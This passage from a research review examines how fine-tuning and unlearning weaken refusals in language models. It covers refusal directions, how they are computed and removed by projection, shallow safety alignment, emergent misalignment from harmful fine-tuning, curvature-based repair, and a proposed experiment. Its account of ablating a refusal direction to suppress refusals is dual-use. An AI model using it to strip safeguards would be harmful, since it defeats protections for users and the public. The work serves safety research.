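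Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping only the part of a mathematics update along the main safety directions preserved more of its benefit than keeping an equally large part along random directions. In the same test on an update from harmful training, the part along the safety directions preserved more of the harm. These directions therefore seem to be ones in which any training has a strong effect. The researchers also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the main safety directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, and mathematics performance fell more.

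This evidence is compatible with Guo and colleagues' curvature measurements. Refusals may now be most sensitive to weight changes in directions other than those in which safety training moved the weights, and changes in those sensitive directions may affect more than safety. If the shared-weights account is right, a developer can't protect refusals by freezing a separate safety region. The robot experiments also support this account, since subtracting one skill's task vector destroyed other skills even when the cosines between their task vectors were close to zero.

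### One refusal direction or several

In activation space, researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is that difference scaled to length 1, they remove the direction from a state $h$ by computing

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, traces the single-direction account of refusal to Arditi and colleagues. They reported in 2024 that removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful prompts and that adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

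*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the same two effects in a control test on WMDP. Removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse when it had to write an answer, but barely changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. This helps explain why WMDP scores are such a poor indicator of refusals.

Other work finds more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in every model it tested, regions of activation space with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusals. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* also describes, separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal state still marked the prompt as harmful. A model that stops refusing after unlearning might likewise still distinguish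 dangerous requests from harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. At a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction leaves the other with 87% of its length. Even so, adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between correct and false refusals. According to the paper, this is because the categories share a core of internal features, while the features specific to each category mostly affect how the model words its refusal.

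The unlearning results fit a shared core with separate parts better than they fit a single direction. *Beyond Forgetting* nearly eliminated Llama-3's refusals by removing one direction during unlearning, but Zephyr kept about half of its refusals. When Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned physical-safety refusals, refusals in other domains fell by very uneven amounts. A single direction could still produce uneven losses if some refusals were weaker to begin with, so this evidence doesn't rule it out.

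The method of safety training also affects the refusal direction. In versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on matched data, preference training and ordinary training on refusals led to fairly similar directions, while training that included written reasoning led to a different one. An unlearning update that spares refusals in one model may therefore damage them in another that was safety-trained on the same examples with a different method.

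### The first few words

Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that helps explain why the opening matters. If $S$ is the share of replies that are safe, a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes it by about

$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{\text{openings}} \pi(\text{opening})\;P(1-P)\;\big(p^{\text{safe}} - p^{\text{unsafe}}\big)\cdot\Delta z$$

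For each opening of a reply, including the empty one, $P$ is the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The vectors $p^{\text{safe}}$ and $p^{\text{unsafe}}$ give the next-token probabilities among replies that end up safe and unsafe, respectively.

The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when refusal and compliance are equally likely. If a model refuses a request half the time, the factor is 0.25 before the first token. Once the model has written "I can't", $P$ might be 0.99 and the factor about 0.01, so changing the logits at that point has little effect on whether the reply is safe.

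Guo and colleagues tested the shallow account by starting the fine-tuned model's replies with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in the Llama version with the most safety training, but only from 86% to 35% in a version trained on 256 safety examples, so the opening didn't fully determine whether an answer was safe. A model that had never had safety training might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from surviving safety training. Guo and colleagues also found that training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero.

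Huang and colleagues offer better evidence that some effect of safety training survives its reversal. They safety-trained models for different lengths of time, reversed the training, and chose versions whose safety scores had all returned to about the starting level. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had first been trained for longer relearned faster. Models that behave the same can therefore differ in ways that a refusal test won't detect.

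The variety of the safety data also matters. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Compared at the same level of safety, the models trained on narrower sets lost it faster, even when the later training used only ordinary Alpaca instructions. By analogy, unlearning may damage refusals more easily in a model that learned to refuse with one stock phrase. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so none of the four unlearning rules has yet been tested this way.

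### Predicting which refusals an update will reach

Similarity in activation space can predict where an update in weight space will have side effects, and a short calculation shows why. Take one weight matrix that multiplies an internal state $h$, and let $e$ be the error signal that reaches the matrix's output during training. The gradient for one prompt is $e\,h^\top$, so the overlap between the gradients for two prompts is

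$$(e_1\cdot e_2)\,(h_1\cdot h_2)$$

This is the approximation from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* written for a single matrix. Similar states make the overlap large, but the error signals determine its sign. Unlearning harmful answers and unlearning refusals may use the same prompts, and so start from the same states, but push refusals in opposite directions.

Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether the original model's states alone could predict which refusals it would lose after unlearning. For 200 prompts in each of seven domains, they recorded the state at the last token of the prompt in layer 5, because earlier work suggested that models begin to separate requests to refuse from others at about that depth. They found the main direction for cybersecurity and the main direction for physical safety, then measured how closely states from the other domains aligned with each. In Mistral,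 the cybersecurity direction was most similar to physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety direction overlapped with all the other domains. The refusals lost after unlearning followed the same pattern. With only two forget sets, though, many other differences between the sets could produce the same match.

Li, Dai and colleagues had far more data, but it came from fine-tuning with harmful answers, not from unlearning. After fine-tuning, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. It was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the prompts themselves don't account for the correlation. Part of it may come from how open-ended the prompts are, because open-ended prompts lay closer to the training data in three of the four datasets. The insecure-code data did not show this pattern.

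Distance was also a poor predictor when prompts differed in wording but not in meaning. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of eight questions, which changed how evil the answers were by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. The correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for a direction they had fitted to predict evil answers on other prompts. Distance seems to indicate which topics an update will affect, but it is little help in predicting the effect of small changes in wording.

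*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also predicted harm from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Its predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also tended to shift in more similar directions. A developer could use such measures before unlearning to choose which refusals to test or add to the retain set, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

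### What plots and correlations leave open

Some researchers infer from two-dimensional plots that fine-tuning leaves safety in place. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues plotted the loss on harmful content around a Llama-3 model before and after fine-tuning (*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The curvature patterns differed by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general instructions. Across six models, losses on individual harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995.

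Each plot covers two directions out of billions, and the researchers chose those directions separately for each model, so the two plots may not show the same plane. The correlations could also occur alongside a large change in behaviour. If three harmful answers had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 2, 3 and 4 afterwards, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model would have become far more likely to give each of them.

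Their repair method is more informative than the plots. It raises the loss on harmful content, as gradient ascent does, but adjusts the update for the curvature of the retain loss:

$$d = H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Dividing by curvature makes the update move a hundredth as far in a direction with a curvature of 100 as in one with a curvature of 1, for the same gradient. With this method, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model gave harmful replies to 3.0% of test prompts, compared with 8.1% to 21.3% under three other defences. This supports using curvature to limit side effects. It doesn't show that the original refusals survived, because raising the loss on harmful answers could reduce harmful replies whether or not they did.

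Interventions inside the model can also mislead. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 97% of the gap between the refusal and compliance logits. But that state nearly determines the next token, so copying it had to restore most of the gap. The refusal-region plots were weakened by the same problem. Copying the state at earlier layers is a stronger test, and it had a smaller effect.

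The length of the update also complicates comparisons between unlearning methods. The methods in MUBENCH ran at very different strengths, so a ranking of their side effects can reflect those settings as much as any difference in the direction of the updates.

### An experiment that matches size and forgetting

A researcher could separate length from direction by starting with one safety-trained model and running all four update rules on three forget sets: invented biographies, harmful answers, and refusals on one topic. For the biographies, the reference model would be the one that has already learned them. The researcher would vary the learning rate, the number of steps, β and α, and save many versions of the model.

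The first comparison would use model versions that have forgotten equally well, judged by written answers to reworded questions as well as by the probabilities of the original answers. This step could adapt Huang and colleagues' method of matching safety scores. The second comparison would also match the length of the update, both overall and within each layer, since the same total length can do different damage in early and late layers. Some rules may not produce enough forgetting at the chosen length. The researcher should report those gaps, because they show that a rule needs a longer update to produce the same forgetting.

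The overlap and curvature along each update are cheap to estimate without computing $H$. For a small distance ε, the researcher can measure the refusal loss at three points on the line through the reference model:

$$g\cdot u \approx \frac{L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon u)-L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}-\varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon u)+L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}}-\varepsilon u)-2L_s(\theta_{\text{ref}})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

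Measuring the loss at larger distances along the same line would show where the second-order approximation stops working. Random updates of the same length in each layer would provide a control, as in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments.

The tests should separately count refusals of dangerous requests in several domains, false refusals on XSTest, and broken replies. If the unlearning objectives do equal damage when matched for forgetting and update length, their usual differences come mainly from how far they move the weights. If they still differ, the direction of the update matters, and researchers can test this by removing the component of each update that overlaps with the safety gradient and checking whether refusals return. Another test would add the original refusal direction back to the unlearned model's activations. If the model then refused only dangerous requests, that would suggest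 it can still tell them apart from other requests, but if it refused everything, that would show only that the direction still triggers refusal.
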